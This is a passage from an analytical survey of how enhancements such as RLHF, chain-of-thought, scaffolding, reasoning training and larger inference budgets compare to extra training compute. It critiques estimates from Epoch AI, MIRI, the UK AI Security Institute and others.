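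The GSM8K figure also depends on which prompt the baseline uses. PaLM's scores in the table are almost the same as those that Wei and colleagues reported with chain-of-thought prompting, so the baseline already includes one enhancement. Without that prompt, PaLM scored 4.9% at 8B and 17.9% at 540B. A straight line through those two scores gives Minerva 8B with voting a gain of about 2,000x instead of 7x. The larger figure covers three enhancements and the smaller one covers two. They differ by a factor of about 300 because the prompt raised the 540B model's score, which made the baseline steeper. The prompt didn't improve the 8B model's score, so that factor shouldn't be read as the gain from chain-of-thought prompting.

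Minerva's results also aren't enough to tell whether the gains from fine-tuning and voting multiply. According to the survey's table, voting multiplied the gain from fine-tuning by about 700 on MATH and by 1.2 on GSM8K, while Lifland and colleagues estimated a gain of 1.4x to 2x for voting alone. The 1.2 is probably too low, because the two GSM8K figures don't seem to come from the same model. Fine-tuning gave a gain of about 2.6x at 8B and about 5x at 62B, but the combined gain of 6x fits only the 8B model. A proper test would also need PaLM's scores with voting and no fine-tuning, which the survey's table omits.

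### InstructGPT

The survey's other very large combined gain is over 3,900x, for InstructGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, fine-tuned GPT-3 to do what users ask. They hired about 40 contractors and proceeded in three steps:

1. The contractors wrote good responses to some of about 13,000 prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on these demonstrations.
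2. The contractors ranked several responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. The researchers used the rankings to train a reward model, which predicts the response that people will prefer.
3. Reinforcement learning adjusted the fine-tuned model so that its responses scored higher with the reward model.

People preferred responses from the 1.3B InstructGPT model to those from the plain 175B GPT-3. The two rounds of fine-tuning together used about 0.3% as much compute as the original training and did not increase inference compute.

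Davidson and colleagues obtained the lower bound of 3,900x by multiplying two gains. They estimated that training on demonstrations improved preference ratings more than a 30-fold increase in model size would have, and that reinforcement learning then improved them more than a further 130-fold increase would have. No direct comparison could give a bound this high, because the 1.3B model is only about 130 times smaller than the largest GPT-3.

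This multiplication only works if the first gain is the same at different scales. Suppose a small model with reinforcement learning matches a model 130 times larger that has learned only from demonstrations. Getting to 3,900x requires assuming that demonstrations are also worth 30x for the larger model. But the 30x appears to be the ratio between 175B and 6B parameters, which would make it a measurement on the 6B model. A footnote to the same estimate gives 520x instead, from multiplying 4 by 130. Davidson and colleagues also credit a better prompt with over 130x on these ratings. Multiplying 3,900x by that gain would give over 500,000x.

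Preference ratings have a poor baseline too. Ouyang and colleagues observe that larger models are not inherently better at following a user's intent. A plain language model continues text, and a larger one may only do so more fluently. Reinforcement learning also optimised InstructGPT for predicted human preference, which is very close to what the ratings measure, so Davidson and colleagues call the metric overly optimistic.

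On many public benchmarks, InstructGPT did no better than GPT-3. The survey lists three exceptions, TruthfulQA and two summarisation benchmarks, with gains of over 130x. The TruthfulQA figure is weak evidence, since larger plain GPT-3 models did no better than the 1.3B one on that test.

InstructGPT's first version did worse than GPT-3 on two reading comprehension tests, a text completion test and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues greatly reduced these declines by mixing text like GPT-3's training data into the reinforcement learning. A combination of enhancements can therefore have a very high gain on one task and a gain below 1x on another, and adding another enhancement can change both gains.

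### An attempt to add everything up

Lifland and colleagues tried to estimate the total gain from all known enhancements and how fast it was growing. They were interested in models whose parameters have been published or stolen, because anyone with a copy can keep adding new enhancements to it.

"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" starts from gains adjusted to an average task. One rule of thumb for the adjustment is to divide tasks into five important areas, such as mathematics, coding and question answering, and keep a fifth of the gain for each area in which the technique helps. The paper estimates the gain from WebGPT's browser at 20x for question answering and counts it as helping in two areas, which gives 20 × 2/5, or 8x. This is close to the arithmetic mean of the gains across the five areas. If the browser made no difference in the other three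 areas, the geometric mean would be only 20^(2/5), or about 3.3x.

They then combined the techniques within each category. Each new technique received a composability exponent between 0 and 1, and they raised the smaller of the two gains to this power before multiplying. An exponent of 1 means that the gains multiply in full, and 0 means that the weaker technique adds nothing. For tools, they started from 8x for WebGPT, gave RETRO a gain of 2x with an exponent of 0.2, and gave Toolformer 7x with an exponent of 0.3:

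8 × 2^0.2 × 7^0.3 ≈ 16

Full multiplication would have given 112x. The exponents are guesses, based on how similar the techniques seemed.

To combine the five categories, they sorted the totals from largest to smallest and raised each to a smaller power than the one before:

total gain = C₀ × C₁^M × C₂^(M²) × C₃^(M³) × C₄^(M⁴)

C₀ is the largest category total and M is a constant. They chose M = 0.6, which gives the following result for the end of 2023:

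| Category | Total | Power | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data | 169x | 1 | 169x |
| Solution choice | 161x | 0.6 | 21x |
| Prompting | 45x | 0.36 | 3.9x |
| Scaffolding | 44x | 0.216 | 2.3x |
| Tools | 16x | 0.13 | 1.4x |
| **Combined** | | | **about 45,000x** |

The total for the data category seems to contain a mistake. It starts at 30x for InstructGPT and rises to 134x after adding a method in which models write their own coding puzzles. But Lifland and colleagues gave that method an exponent of 0, so the total should have stayed at 30x. The last technique in the category would then have raised it to 38x instead of 169x, and the combined gain would be about 19,000x.

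A bigger problem is that the result depends so much on M:

| M | Combined gain | Trend, in orders of magnitude a year | Growth per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | about 1,200x | 0.6 | 4x |
| 0.45 | about 5,700x | 0.8 | 6x |
| 0.6 | about 45,000x | 1 | 10x |
| 0.8 | about 2.4 million x | 1.6 | 40x |
| 1 (plain multiplication) | about 860 million x | not estimated | not estimated |

Lifland and colleagues consider values from 0.3 to 0.8 defensible, and the combined gain changes by a factor of 2,000 over that range. The formula also uses the same constant for every pair of categories and discounts categories by their size rather than their overlap. Prompting and scaffolding would therefore get the same exponents whether they fixed the same mistakes or completely different ones.

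The main evidence for a high value of M was that the gains from ReAct and LATS seemed to multiply in full on HotpotQA, where ReAct gave a gain of 4x, LATS 400x, and the two together about 1,800x. But both versions of LATS already used ReAct, so the comparison doesn't show how well the two combine.

Inference compute is another reason to doubt the high totals. Lifland and colleagues limited their definition to enhancements that increase inference compute by at most 100 times, although their list includes a verifier at 200 times and LATS at about 160 times. When enhancements are combined, their increases in inference compute could multiply in full even if their gains do not. If every call within LATS wrote a chain of thought ten times longer than the answer, and a verifier chose among 100 complete searches, inference compute would rise by a factor of about 320,000. The total gain is supposed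 to describe the best combination that someone could afford, and this one would be too expensive for most purposes.

In METR's agent experiment, added tools and a reward model were together worth only about 2x in training compute. With M = 0.6, the category totals for tools, scaffolding and solution choice alone would combine to about 4,200x. The two figures are only roughly comparable, because METR used simpler techniques and started from a model that already had a basic scaffold. Even so, the gap is large enough that the higher estimate needs better support than guessed exponents.

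### The trend of tenfold a year

Lifland and colleagues recalculated the total at the date of each new technique and fitted a line. With M = 0.6, the total grew about tenfold a year. The endpoints give a similar rate of roughly 9x a year, as the total rose from 26x with few-shot prompting in May 2020 to about 45,000x in October 2023.

They ask readers not to take this number too seriously, because the choice of starting point is ambiguous, the historical totals don't clearly follow a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and most of the inputs are guesses. They also identify several biases. Newer techniques tend to use more compute, so the trend would be slower with compute held constant. But they also left out many techniques because no one had published the necessary data. They expect these biases to roughly cancel out but have no measurements to confirm this.

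The trend also combines estimates from different models. The few-shot estimate comes from GPT-3, the chain-of-thought estimate from PaLM and the LATS estimate from GPT-3.5. A person with a stolen copy of GPT-3 could not necessarily have obtained all these gains, because many techniques work poorly on weaker models. If researchers keep moving on to techniques that suit the latest models, the published gains can keep growing even as each older model runs out of room for improvement.

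Lifland and colleagues illustrate this limit with GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. They argue that it would be practically impossible to find enhancements that make GPT-2 as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming. Since GPT-4 used roughly 10,000 times as much training compute, the total gain for GPT-2 on this task must be below about 10,000.

Their own estimate of 45,000x is above that ceiling. This suggests that the formula overestimates the total for at least some models, although the two figures concern different tasks and models and so don't strictly contradict each other. The ceiling would presumably be higher for stronger models, which can use more techniques, and it would also vary by task. For example, a calculator could bring GPT-2 much closer to GPT-4 at multiplying large numbers than any prompt could at writing programs.

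### Tracking performance instead

By the end of the project, Lifland and colleagues had concluded that the compute-equivalent gain has serious flaws, including its dependence on the slope of the baseline and a definition that becomes vague when the gain is large. It is fairly clear what training the same model with three times as much compute would involve, but with 10,000 times as much, one has to decide what else the developer may change.

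If the developer adds chips and changes nothing else, the extra compute will probably be used badly and the compute-equivalent gain will look very large. Allowing sensible adjustments to the data and the training process lowers the gain. But some of those adjustments are themselves algorithmic improvements, and there is no obvious way to decide which ones to allow.

They tentatively recommend that future work focus mostly on raw performance, especially over long periods, though they still see some value in using compute-equivalent gain for small changes. For a risk assessment, this means choosing benchmarks for the dangerous capability and recording how scores change as people add enhancements to a fixed model.

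Minerva supports the case for reporting raw score gains. Saying that the 8B model improved by 24 points on both benchmarks is more useful than saying that its compute-equivalent gain was a million times on one and seven times on the other. Raw scores are still hard to compare between benchmarks, but they avoid the long extrapolations that produced the largest compute-equivalent gains.

### Testing whether enhancements overlap

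Davidson and colleagues suspect that returns diminish when several enhancements target the same task, but found few studies that report results for enhancements both separately and together. A test of two enhancements requires four scores from the same model. In this invented example, the baseline rises by 10 points per tenfold increase in compute:

| Enhancements | Score | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
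| None | 40% | 1x |
| A | 47% | 5x |
| B | 47% | 5x |
| A and B | 50% | 10x |

If the two 5x gains multiplied, the combination would score 54% and be worth 25x. The actual gain of 10x corresponds to a composability exponent of about 0.43, because 5 × 5^0.43 is about 10. An experiment like this would replace the guesses with measurements. Lifland and colleagues note that the code for many techniques is freely available, so a researcher could run every combination on a set of benchmarks. With one technique from each of the five categories, either on or off, there would be 32 combinations to test per model.

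The total score can still be misleading when it is close to 100%. Suppose enhancements A and B each fix 60% of a model's mistakes, independently of each other. Starting from 50%, either one alone raises the score to 80%, and both together raise it to 92%. The second enhancement adds only 12 points instead of 30, although it still fixes 60% of the remaining mistakes. Comparing answers question by question would distinguish this case from one in which A and B fix the same mistakes.

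In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), AI models write scaffolds for a smaller model, GPT-5.4-mini, which then takes tests of its ability to track what other people believe. The paper examines whether different scaffolds fix the same errors. It also compares the average accuracy of scaffolds that use a given technique with that of scaffolds that do not.

The paper attributes the improvement to two complementary kinds of scaffolding technique. The first kind prevents avoidable errors by enforcing the answer format, sending each question to the right procedure and removing randomness from the output. The second addresses the reasoning itself, for example by tracking each person's beliefs or handing predictable parts of the problem to ordinary code. GPT-5.4-mini could write a useful scaffold for itself, but the highest scores required a scaffold written by a stronger model.

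Comparing averages gives weaker evidence than testing every combination. A scaffold that uses one good technique may also be better in other ways, especially if a stronger model wrote it. And nearly all the scaffolds use the techniques in the first layer, so there are few without them to compare against.

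## Reasoning models: Epoch AI's estimate of about 10x

A reasoning model receives extra training that improves its reasoning, and it produces a much longer chain of thought each time it answers. These two enhancements are hard to separate. In *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), Epoch AI estimated that together they improved performance on several mathematics and science benchmarks as much as a roughly tenfold increase in pre-training compute would.

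### How reasoning training works

Unlike a step-by-step prompt, reasoning training changes the model's parameters. The model attempts many problems with known answers, and reinforcement learning makes it more likely to reason in the ways that led to correct answers.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, is a simple example. According to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025), DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to a pre-trained model, with one reward for a correct answer and another for putting the reasoning in a marked section before the answer. DeepSeek supplied no worked examples, but during training the model began to review its work and try alternative approaches. Its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek trained the next model, DeepSeek-R1, by alternating reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on examples.

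The benefit of reinforcement learning depends on pre-training, because a model that never finds a correct answer earns no reward. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* measured this with small models that were pre-trained on human chess games and then trained on puzzles with reinforcement learning. Models with more pre-training improved faster in the second stage, and a language model trained on mathematics followed the same pattern. A gain measured on one model may therefore not hold for a model with much less or much more pre-training.

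The gains from reasoning training also overlap with those from repeated sampling. In the chess experiments, reinforcement learning clearly raised the chance of solving a puzzle in one attempt, but in the larger models it barely changed the chance that at least one of 16 attempts was correct. Reasoning training may therefore help less for someone who can already sample many answers and check them.

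### Epoch AI's method and results

Epoch AI used the curve-fit method, fitting an S-curve that relates score to pre-training compute for one family of models, such as OpenAI's GPT series. It paired each reasoning model with the ordinary model it was probably built from. For example, it paired o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, with GPT-4o. The gain is the compute at which the curve reaches the reasoning model's score, divided by the ordinary model's training compute.

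On GPQA Diamond, o1 at its high reasoning setting had a gain of about 9x over GPT-4o. Epoch AI repeated the calculation for other OpenAI reasoning models and on two mathematics benchmarks, MATH Level 5 and OTIS Mock AIME, which imitates a difficult competition. It also compared Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can answer with or without "extended thinking", a long chain of thought with an adjustable token limit. The Claude gains ranged from 1x to 100x, with a central estimate of around 10x, and the OpenAI gains were broadly similar.

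Epoch AI suggests this is plausibly a bigger improvement than the Transformer, at least on these benchmarks. That comparison is doubtful because the Transformer's gain over the LSTM already reached 29x in the very small models that Gundlach and colleagues trained.

### How much the estimate depends on guesses

OpenAI has not confirmed which model each reasoning model started from. Epoch AI considers it very possible that o3 was built on GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4o. *RL Environments and RL for Science*, by the chip and AI industry analysis firm SemiAnalysis, claims that GPT-4o was the base for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series. The comparison between the two Claude models relies on Anthropic's description of Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking as an "upgraded version" of its predecessor. If the upgrade included better pre-training, the calculation wrongly attributes the resulting gain to reasoning.

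The central figure of 10x also comes from only two companies' models. Qwen, DeepSeek and Grok had too few data points for a good curve, Llama had no clear reasoning model, and there were no compute estimates for Gemini. DeepSeek's non-reasoning model, V3, had also learned partly from an earlier version of R1, so it was not a clean baseline.

Another weakness is that the final division leaves out GPT-4o's score. Suppose the curve rises by 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, and GPT-4o scores 3 points above it. GPT-4o would then have a "gain" of about 1.8x without any reasoning, and only 5x of the 9x would come from o1's improvements.

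Better pre-training methods bias the result the other way, downward. Newer models in a family usually have both more compute and better methods, which makes the curve steeper than compute alone would. If compute alone adds 12 points per tenfold increase, an improvement of 12 points is worth 10x. If better methods raise the apparent slope to 18 points, the same improvement seems to be worth only 4.6x. Epoch AI notes this risk, and notes that some models may have been trained on the benchmark questions.

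### A test with known base models

In *Scale or Reason?*, Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) avoided the guesswork about pairs. They had one large model, Qwen3-235B, answer each prompt twice, once with its reasoning mode off and once with it on. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models of five sizes on either the plain answers or the answers with reasoning. The table gives their average scores on mathematics problems with open-ended answers. The values in the last column are interpolated between the plain models, or are lower bounds where the reasoning model scored higher than the largest plain model. These values assume that all sizes had the same number of pre-training tokens.

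| Model size | Plain answers | With reasoning | Compute-equivalent gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5B | 17.7% | 22.4% | about 2.2x |
| 1.5B | 24.1% | 43.7% | about 3.8x |
| 3B | 39.9% | 55.4% | over 4.7x |
| 7B | 45.0% | 66.3% | over 2x |
| 14B | 53.6% | 74.7% | no larger model to compare |

These gains are compatible with 10x for larger models, and they seem to grow with model size. But the student models were trained to imitate a stronger model's reasoning, not with reinforcement learning, and the gains don't include the compute that went into that stronger model.

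They also don't account for output length. On open-ended tasks, the reasoning models' outputs were about seven times as long, so the 3B model used roughly 1.5 times as much inference compute per answer as the 14B model it beat. When Boizard and colleagues compared models with equal compute for fine-tuning or for inference, most of the advantage disappeared. For example, a plain 7B model did about as well on these mathematics problems as a 1.5B reasoning model that took 1.6 times as much compute to fine-tune. Reasoning was the better choice only on open-ended tasks with models of at least 7B.

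### Better training or longer thinking

Epoch AI used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to divide the gain into two parts. The improvement from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking represents the gain from training, and the further improvement from switching extended thinking on represents the gain from longer thinking. The two parts were about equal, so if the total gain is 10x, each is about 3.2x, because 3.2 × 3.2 is about 10.

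Even with extended thinking off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor, so the part of the gain attributed to training includes some longer thinking.

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2025) corrected for this with the same data in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*. He plotted Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores against the number of output tokens on a logarithmic axis, found that they rose in a nearly straight line, and extended the line to the length of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers. The gap between the two models at that length is the effect of training, and the rest of the improvement comes from longer outputs. The last column below applies his proportions to a total gain of 10x, assuming a straight baseline.

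| Benchmark | Training, at equal length | Longer outputs | Share from longer outputs | Training's part of a 10x gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH Level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% | about 1.5x |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% | about 2.4x |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% | about 1.2x |

A straight line fits poorly near 0% or 100%, which matters most for Mock AIME, but Ord still found that training contributed less than longer outputs when he used an S-curve.

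I find Ord's split more convincing than the equal one, but it is easy to misread. His percentages show how much of the improvement a user gets only by paying for longer answers, not how much would remain without the training. Finding that out would require scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet at the same lengths. It would probably not have gained 28 points on MATH just by writing 30 times as much, because, as Ord says, training taught the reasoning model to use such long reasoning productively.

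A given model's gain also tends to rise with the token limit, so it has no single value. Later models can need fewer tokens for the same result. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to Ord, accepts that the gains come largely with longer outputs but estimates that the cost of reaching a given capability falls very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to score around 27% in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December.

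### Which tasks improve

Epoch AI also compared the average scores of reasoning models and their ordinary counterparts on every benchmark for which it had pairs. About a tenth of the benchmarks showed essentially no improvement, which corresponds to a gain of 1x. On most of the others, scores rose by more than 5 percentage points. With a baseline that rises by 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, a 5-point improvement corresponds to a gain of about 2.6x, so improvement on most benchmarks doesn't imply a 10x gain on each of them.

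Reasoning improved results a lot on Mock AIME but very little on a creative writing benchmark or on GeoBench, where the model guesses where a photograph was taken. A likely reason is that a program can check the answer to a mathematics problem, which gives reinforcement learning a clear reward, whereas the quality of a story is harder to score. Developers have also put more effort into mathematics than into locating photographs.

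This explanation has exceptions. On AidanBench, which tests creative open-ended answers, several reasoning models beat GPT-4.5, a non-reasoning model known for good writing and probably trained with more compute. Scores on some benchmarks with images also improved.

Reasoning training improved scores on all but a small share of benchmarks, though it may not help as broadly with everyday work. Benchmarks mostly contain self-contained tasks with clear answers because those are easy to grade, and reasoning training also works best on such tasks.

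### When reinforcement learning is a large part of training

Epoch AI calculated the gain by dividing by the ordinary model's training compute, without adding the compute used for reasoning training. This made little difference for the early reasoning models, because it thinks reasoning training added less than 20% to their base models' training compute. Counting an extra 20% would reduce a gain of 9x to 7.5x.

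Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* (2025) collects the few public figures on reinforcement learning compute. Reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1 took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, or 20% of its base model's pre-training compute. The share was below 1% for Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra and below 0.01% for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, but both were first trained on examples generated by other reasoning models, and these percentages exclude the compute for those other models.

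The share has since grown. OpenAI used ten times as much compute for o3's reasoning training as for o1's. Palazzolo reports in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* that xAI said Grok 4 also had ten times as much reinforcement learning as Grok 3. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026), post-training that coding model took more compute than pre-training its base model. Cursor says additional training and reinforcement learning accounted for 85% of the compute for the later Composer 2.5.

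If reinforcement learning counts as training, the compute-equivalent gain should be divided by the total. A model that matches an ordinary one with ten times its pre-training compute would then have these gains:

| Additional training, relative to pre-training | Gain over total training compute |
| --- | --- |
| 1% | 9.9x |
| 20% (DeepSeek-R1) | 8.3x |
| 100% | 5x |
| 570% (Composer 2.5) | 1.5x |

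These figures show how much the choice of denominator can matter. They are not estimates for the named models, since more reinforcement learning should also raise the score. Once the additional training uses as much compute as pre-training, it is part of training rather than a post-training enhancement, which by definition requires a small fraction of the original compute. This distinction also matters for laws that set thresholds in training compute.

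Developers have a reason to keep increasing reinforcement learning's share of training compute. In the chess experiments, the best share rose from 5% to 32% for one model as the total budget grew. But each further tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises total compute by a larger factor. In Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), an early tenfold increase might raise total training compute from 1.01 to 1.1 times the amount used for pre-training. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pre-training, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5, from 2 to 11 times the pre-training amount.

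Ord also estimates that it takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the benefit of 100 times as much inference compute. In the charts he compared, 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised the score on a mathematics competition from about 33% to 66%, while 100 times as much inference compute raised it from 20% to 80%. Epoch AI objects that the charts have few data points and that better algorithms can make the slope for reinforcement learning much steeper. Doubling that slope would reduce Ord's estimate from 10,000 times to 100 times.

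Even the amount of reinforcement learning is hard to state in one unit, because its share looks larger in chip hours or dollars than in FLOP. Much of it consists of generating answers, which uses chips less efficiently than pre-training. Epoch AI's *R and D vs training compute* assumes that reinforcement learning runs at 5% to 20% of a chip's maximum speed, compared with 15% to 35% for pre-training. At the midpoints of these ranges, each FLOP of reinforcement learning takes twice as much chip time.

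### Catch-up progress of 16x to 60x a year

Epoch AI's 10x describes a single change in how developers train models. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on risks from advanced AI, estimates more broadly in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) how quickly the training compute needed to reach an existing level of capability falls.

The analysis uses an index that averages ten benchmarks. For a range of scores on the index, MIRI listed the models that reached each score with less training compute than any earlier model, then fitted a line to their compute over time. The median line falls by 16x a year, and a subjectively weighted average falls by about 60x. After considering other evidence, MIRI settled on 20x a year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 200x.

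The individual lines range from about 2x to 30,000x a year. The steepest begins with Grok 3, which Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched about a week later with far less compute. Developers did not make that much progress in a week. Without Grok 3, the rate for that level is still about 3,000x a year, but such cases barely affect the median of all the lines.

MIRI's rate includes gains from better pre-training, better data and learning from other models' outputs, as well as from reasoning. It uses each reasoning model's score at the highest effort and ignores inference compute, so the benefit of longer thinking appears as a saving in training compute. If the rate was 16x a year for two years, the total gain would be 256x. If the switch to reasoning models contributed a one-time 10x of that, the remaining 26x would be about 5x a year. At 60x a year, the same calculation leaves about 19x a year.

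In a later review of progress in AI software, Epoch AI gives a best guess of 10x a year for all training improvements, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x. This matches the 10x for reasoning models only by coincidence, since that figure is a one-time gain rather than an annual rate.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* compares Qwen3-30B-A3B, with reasoning, to Qwen2.5-72B, which came out 7.5 months earlier and had about ten times as much training compute. The newer model performed better. The two were already close before post-training, although that comparison used different benchmarks. Better pre-training and data may therefore explain most of the tenfold saving in training compute, while reasoning and other post-training may explain the newer model's lead. The newer model was more expensive to run because it used many more tokens at about the same cost per token.

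## Measuring performance against inference budgets

A reasoning model's score depends on how many tokens the model may use, so its compute-equivalent gain changes with the token limit the tester chooses. Testers can instead plot the score at every inference budget without converting it to training compute.

### How to read the curve

The horizontal axis shows the budget per task, usually on a logarithmic scale, and the vertical axis shows the score. Researchers have measured the budget in FLOP, samples, tokens or dollars. Tokens and dollars are more practical for many commercial models, because inference FLOP depend on the number of parameters, which many developers keep secret.

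One set of long runs is enough to draw the whole curve. The tester records how many tokens each run uses before it first reaches a correct answer, then works out how many runs would have succeeded with any smaller budget. Suppose a model attempts a task five times. Four attempts succeed, after 20,000, 300,000, 2 million and 8 million tokens, and the fifth fails. The success rate is then 20% with a budget of 100,000 tokens, 40% with 1 million and 80% with 10 million.

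An ordinary benchmark score is a single point on this curve. A tester who capped the budget at 1 million tokens would report 40% and have no way of knowing that ten times the budget would double the score. If the curve is still rising at the cap, the score is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

Which of two methods performs better can also depend on the inference budget. *Interaction Scaling* (2026) compared two ways of using Claude Sonnet 4 on 15 hard programming tasks. With 1,000 tokens, sampling several independent answers solved 80% of the tasks, while a loop in which the model revised its program after feedback solved 58%. With 5,000 tokens, the loop solved 93% and sampling solved 78%.

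### Twelve models on seven benchmarks

The largest set of such curves comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, ran three generations of Claude Opus (4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three of GPT-5 (5, 5.2 and 5.4) on five benchmarks. They added earlier AISI results on two cybersecurity benchmarks, bringing the total to twelve models.

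All six models in the main experiment used the same simple scaffold, with three ways to spend more compute:

- Each run had a budget of 5 to 30 million tokens.
- When the text in the model's context passed 130,000 tokens, the model summarised its earlier work and carried on.
- The model could submit up to 999 answers per run, though a run ended early if the model kept submitting the same one.

The scaffold showed the model whether each answer was correct in half the runs, and confirmed only that it had saved the answer in the other half. The table compares scores at the largest budget commonly used in published evaluations with scores at the new cap. The last column gives the average gain per tenfold increase in budget.

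| Benchmark | Usual budget | New cap | Average gain | Gain per tenfold increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 1M | 10M | 11.7 points | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5M | 11.9 points | about 6 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3M | 10M | 1.3 points | about 9 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 16M | 30M | 0.3 points | about 1 point |
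| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10M | 0.3 points | about 0.1 points |

McFadyen and colleagues conclude that scores on the two software benchmarks have little room to improve beyond the usual budgets. That seems right for SWE-Bench Pro, but TerminalBench's gain of 1.3 points is large for a budget increase of only 37%. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, which summarises the research for a wider audience, instead reports a rise of about 25% on both benchmarks between 1 million and 10 million tokens.

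The FrontierMath figure is the least certain, because the test used only 12 problems and a gain of 11.7 percentage points amounts to less than one and a half problems. Gains also varied a lot between models on both FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam.

To decide whether a curve had levelled off, McFadyen and colleagues measured the improvement over the last doubling of the budget. They counted a curve as still rising if it gained at least 0.3 points over that doubling, or about 1 point per tenfold increase. All six models passed this test on TerminalBench, as did all ten models on a set of 71 hacking challenges. The test is easy to pass, since three more successes among a model's 860 TerminalBench runs would be enough. On HealthBench, every model levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens.

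A run also counts as a success in these curves if any of its answers was correct, even if the model did not identify it as correct and later replaced it. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer in the runs without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks. Feedback mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam, where further submissions added 25 points with feedback and 9 without.

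### One long run or ten short ones

The same total budget can pay for one long run (serial scaling) or several shorter ones (parallel scaling). McFadyen and colleagues compared a single run with ten runs that each had a tenth of the tokens:

| Benchmark | One long run | Ten short runs | Budget at which ten runs overtake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | about 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | about 219,000 |
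| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10M |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30M |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10M |

The ten runs count as a success if any of them finds a correct answer, so the figures apply only if someone can tell which answer is correct. Short runs also have to be long enough to make progress on the task, which explains why they overtake so late on the last three benchmarks.

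The HealthBench gain is probably too high. Another language model graded the answers, and an answer counted as correct if it scored above 0.38 out of 1. Compared with two stronger graders, this one overrated 17% of answers by more than 0.2 and underrated 18% by as much. The highest-scoring of ten answers is likely to be one that the grader overrated, so these errors don't cancel out as McFadyen and colleagues argue, although they would in an average. If the errors were independent, at least one of the ten answers would be overrated by more than 0.2 about 84% of the time. The same check on Humanity's Last Exam found almost no wrong answers marked as correct, so that gain is more reliable.

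*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) suggests using the remaining tokens for a new attempt once a run gains fewer than 400 points on the Elo scale used in chess for each tenfold increase in tokens. Independent attempts improve at that rate. If one set of attempts is ten times as large as another, the best attempt overall will be in the larger set ten times out of eleven, and odds of 10 to 1 correspond to 400 Elo points. The agents in the study kept improving from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, but their rate of improvement declined after an early peak.

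### Do newer models gain more?

Newer models scored higher at the largest budget on every benchmark except HealthBench, where release date made almost no difference. The higher scores came mainly from solving harder tasks and succeeding more consistently. Newer models used fewer tokens on only some benchmarks.

It is less clear whether newer models also gain more from each extra token. McFadyen and colleagues found a clearly steeper curve for newer models on three of six benchmarks: FrontierMath, TerminalBench and the hacking challenges. On each of the first two, the newer model had the steeper curve in 12 of 15 pairs. With only six models, a pattern at least that strong, in either direction, would occur by chance about one time in seven. The evidence is much stronger for the hacking challenges, where the curves of ten models steepen in almost perfect order of release. Parallel runs, by contrast,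 helped newer models less on all five benchmarks, and on FrontierMath three of the newest models did slightly worse with ten short runs than with one long one.

The budget can also change how fast AI seems to be progressing. AISI estimates how long a hacking task can be, in hours of skilled human work, for a model to complete it 80% of the time. For the best current models, this length is about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. Among models from the past year, the upward trend in this length is about 60% steeper at the larger budget. This is probably because the number of tokens a task needs grows roughly in proportion to the time it takes a person, so a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first. The 14-hour figure is uncertain because the longest task in the set was 12 hours when AISI described the set earlier in 2026.

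### Can a cheap model catch up with a strong one?

*How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured budgets in dollars. It tested how much five low-cost models gained from extra inference, and whether they could match a single answer from a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, at the same cost. The 350 tasks covered mathematics, programming, office-style app workflows and command-line work.

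Each cheap model first answered once. For mathematics and programming, the researchers then tried three ways of spending more:

- The model wrote two answers. A vote chose between them in mathematics, and the example tests in the problem statement did so in programming.
- The model wrote three answers and then picked one itself.
- The model criticised its answer and revised it if necessary. Only two models had enough context for this.

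The first method's total token limit was twice the limit for a single answer, and the other methods' limit was four times as high. Every call counted towards the token total, including those for choosing and criticising answers.

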